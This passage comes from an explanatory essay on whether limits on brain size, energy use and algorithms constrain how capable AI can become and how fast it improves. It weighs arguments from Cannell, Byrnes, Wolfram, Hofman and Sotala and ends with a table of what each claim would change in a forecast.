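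Byrnes makes the same point about cost. He says that if an AI with human-level ability used 1,000 times as much power as a brain, its electricity would still cost less than his local minimum wage. At 10 kilowatts and 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $1.50 an hour. Cannell largely agreed, and replied that GPU supply was a much tighter limit than electricity. He also calculated that the world's power production could run about 250 million AIs at 20 kilowatts each.

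Cannell's essay even forecasts enormous total ability across many AI agents. He writes that if researchers knew the brain's remaining secrets, they could train a brain-sized model on about 1,000 GPUs in a month or less for about $1 million, and run about 1,000 agents with it. He thinks the world could power billions of such agents.

His figures are also compatible with the speed that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. He estimates that brain-like hardware would use 10 watts at the brain's top speed of about 1,000 impulses a second, and that its power use would rise in proportion to its speed. Hardware that ran 10,000 times faster would therefore need 100 kilowatts. In an hour, it would do more than a year's worth of thinking and use about $15 of electricity. Energy efficiency alone doesn't rule out such hardware, but none exists, and removing the heat from something as small as a brain would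 be very hard.

A slow takeoff also requires that AI's algorithms leave little room for improvement. Cannell argues that evolution made the brain's hardware efficient and also had time to optimize its learning methods. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative", and his best evidence comes from vision, which evolution had far longer to refine than mathematics or engineering. Better algorithms have sometimes mattered more than better hardware. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. One planning problem is weak evidence about general intelligence, but it shows that a limit on hardware needn't stop progress.

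In his exchange with DaemonicSigil's readers, Cannell expected AI progress to be mostly smooth but "crazy transformative", culminating around 2048, rather than stalling near the human level. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* likewise argues from engineering limits that an AI is unlikely to leap ahead suddenly, perhaps during training. Both claims are about the rate of progress, so someone could accept them and still expect machines to become far more intelligent than humans.

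### New abilities in larger networks

Stephen Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), asks whether a much larger brain would have new kinds of ability or only do familiar things better. He observes that artificial neural networks seem to have passed a series of thresholds as they grew. Humans have language, in which they can combine words into endless new meanings, and cats, which have far fewer neurons, apparently don't. The world also has many more regularities than our concepts capture. He infers from this that a larger brain could use more concepts and reach higher levels of abstraction.

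Human languages have about 30,000 common words each, and Wolfram suggests that a brain with far more neurons might handle millions. It might also follow more deeply nested sentences, because it could hold more unfinished phrases in mind. It might even fly a quadcopter unaided. Wolfram notes that people couldn't fly these four-rotor aircraft until computers took over most of the work, apparently because there was too much to control at once.

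Neuron number can't be the whole explanation, since an elephant has about three times as many neurons as a human and no known language like ours. Wolfram acknowledges that cats might lack language partly because their bodies aren't equipped for speech. An apparent threshold can also result from how researchers measure ability. If a task has ten steps and a network's success rate on each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its success rate on the whole task rises from 11 to 60 percent. The network seems to have gained a new ability, although it has improved only moderately at each step. Such a gain can matter a great deal in practice without requiring a new kind of thought.

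Wolfram also doesn't work out how a brain with 100 trillion neurons would stay connected. The illustrative calculation keeps the number of links per neuron and the fiber thickness fixed. On those assumptions, a brain with 1,000 times the human number of neurons would need a cortex about 8,900 times as large, or roughly 10 cubic meters. Signals would take about 20 times as long to cross it, so a typical long-distance delay would grow from 20 milliseconds to about 0.4 seconds. That might be acceptable for mathematics but not for catching a ball. An artificial network of that size would avoid most of this delay.

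Wolfram does propose one limit that also applies to machines. Some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning the only general way to learn their outcome is to run every step. No finite brain, however large, could find a shortcut for all of them. This limits prediction, but Wolfram doesn't say at what level of ability it would stop further gains, so a forecaster can't derive a numerical ceiling from it.

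### Larger human brains

Hofman's ceiling matters most for forecasts about people, because it concerns brains with our layout. Even for people, it has little bearing on modest improvements. Parents who chose embryos by genetic predictors of test scores, for example, would be selecting variants that mostly needn't act through brain size, since brain size accounts for little of the variation in scores.

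If someone tried to raise IQ scores through brain size alone, the ceiling would still be far off. One standard deviation of brain volume is associated with a difference of about 3.6 IQ points. Even if size caused all of that difference and the trend continued, a 15-point gain would require about 540 more cubic centimeters. The resulting brain would be roughly 1,940 cubic centimeters, well above the normal range but little more than half of Hofman's limit of 3,500.

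Birth and childhood would be more immediate problems. A newborn's brain already uses 65 percent of the body's resting energy, according to Fox. Modern medicine and plentiful food could ease some of the constraints that applied during evolution, but a much larger brain might develop abnormally, and nobody has shown how to enlarge one safely.

A wiring limit would matter more if someone wanted to double or triple the size of the brain. In the prize discussion, Byrnes imagined an advanced AI that grows brains in vats, each "far larger (and hence smarter)" than a person could carry around. Chilled liquid would cool them, and radio links would connect them to robot bodies. Cannell objected that they would take too long to train. Hofman's objection could also be raised against Byrnes's inference that larger brains would be smarter. A vat removes the limits of the skull and birth canal, and better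 cooling deals with heat, but signals would still have to cross a larger brain through axons. Byrnes's warehouse of brains could avoid that problem if each one stayed near human size, although the brains would then have to communicate with each other.

### What a forecaster should change

The table shows what each claim would change in a forecast if it were true.

| Claim | Highest attainable level | Rate of progress |
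|---|---|---|
| A primate brain works best at about 3,500 cubic centimeters | Limits brains with our layout, not machines | No change for AI |
| Extra neurons bring diminishing returns | No fixed maximum | Smaller gains from size alone |
| The brain is near the energy limit for conventional computers | No clear change | Slower improvement in hardware after AI matches the brain |
| Larger networks gain new kinds of ability | Higher, by an unknown amount | Possible jumps |
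| Some processes have no shortcut | Limits every finite mind, at an unknown level | No clear change |

Hofman's ceiling, then, should not change forecasts of how capable AI can become or how fast it will improve. Power, chips, data, algorithms and the automation of research affect the rate of progress much more directly. Cannell estimated in 2023 that Nvidia made only a few hundred thousand high-end GPUs a year. He had earlier calculated from the scaling of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that a model would need to train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person encounters to match human performance. Those figures are now old, but shortages of chips or text would slow AI developers regardless of the best size for a primate brain.

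Automated research could have the opposite effect. Sotala describes a "speed explosion" in which digital researchers design faster computers, run on them and finish the next design sooner. Amdahl's law applies here too. If AI made 80 percent of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, research would be only five times as fast. Building factories and running physical experiments could easily make up the remaining 20 percent.

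The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes three possible paths for AI progress through 2030. Progress could slow or level off because of bottlenecks such as data or energy, continue at about its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. All three are compatible with a ceiling on primate brains, so evidence for that ceiling is no reason to favor the slowest path.

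### Why continued progress doesn't rule out a ceiling

Rising AI scores also don't prove that intelligence has no maximum. Suppose ability would double every year if there were no ceiling, but its growth slows smoothly as it approaches one. Ability would still grow by about 98 percent in the next year at 1 percent of the maximum, and by about 83 percent at 9 percent of the maximum. Ordinary measurement error could hide that slowdown, so several years of steady growth are little evidence against a ceiling that is still far away.

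Progress can also look steady while returns are diminishing. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose each extra point on such an index needed 10 percent more computing than the last. A developer who increased computing 4.2-fold a year would gain about 15 points every year, in a straight line. If the developer could only double computing each year, the gain would fall to about 7 points, even though the ceiling had not changed.

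Conversely, readers can just as easily mistake a score that stops rising at 100 percent for the limit of a system's ability, when the test simply has no harder questions. An index can keep rising when researchers add harder tests, but each point doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in what a system can accomplish. To find a ceiling, researchers would need to keep increasing resources and improving methods, and see ability stay flat on tasks that still leave room for improvement.
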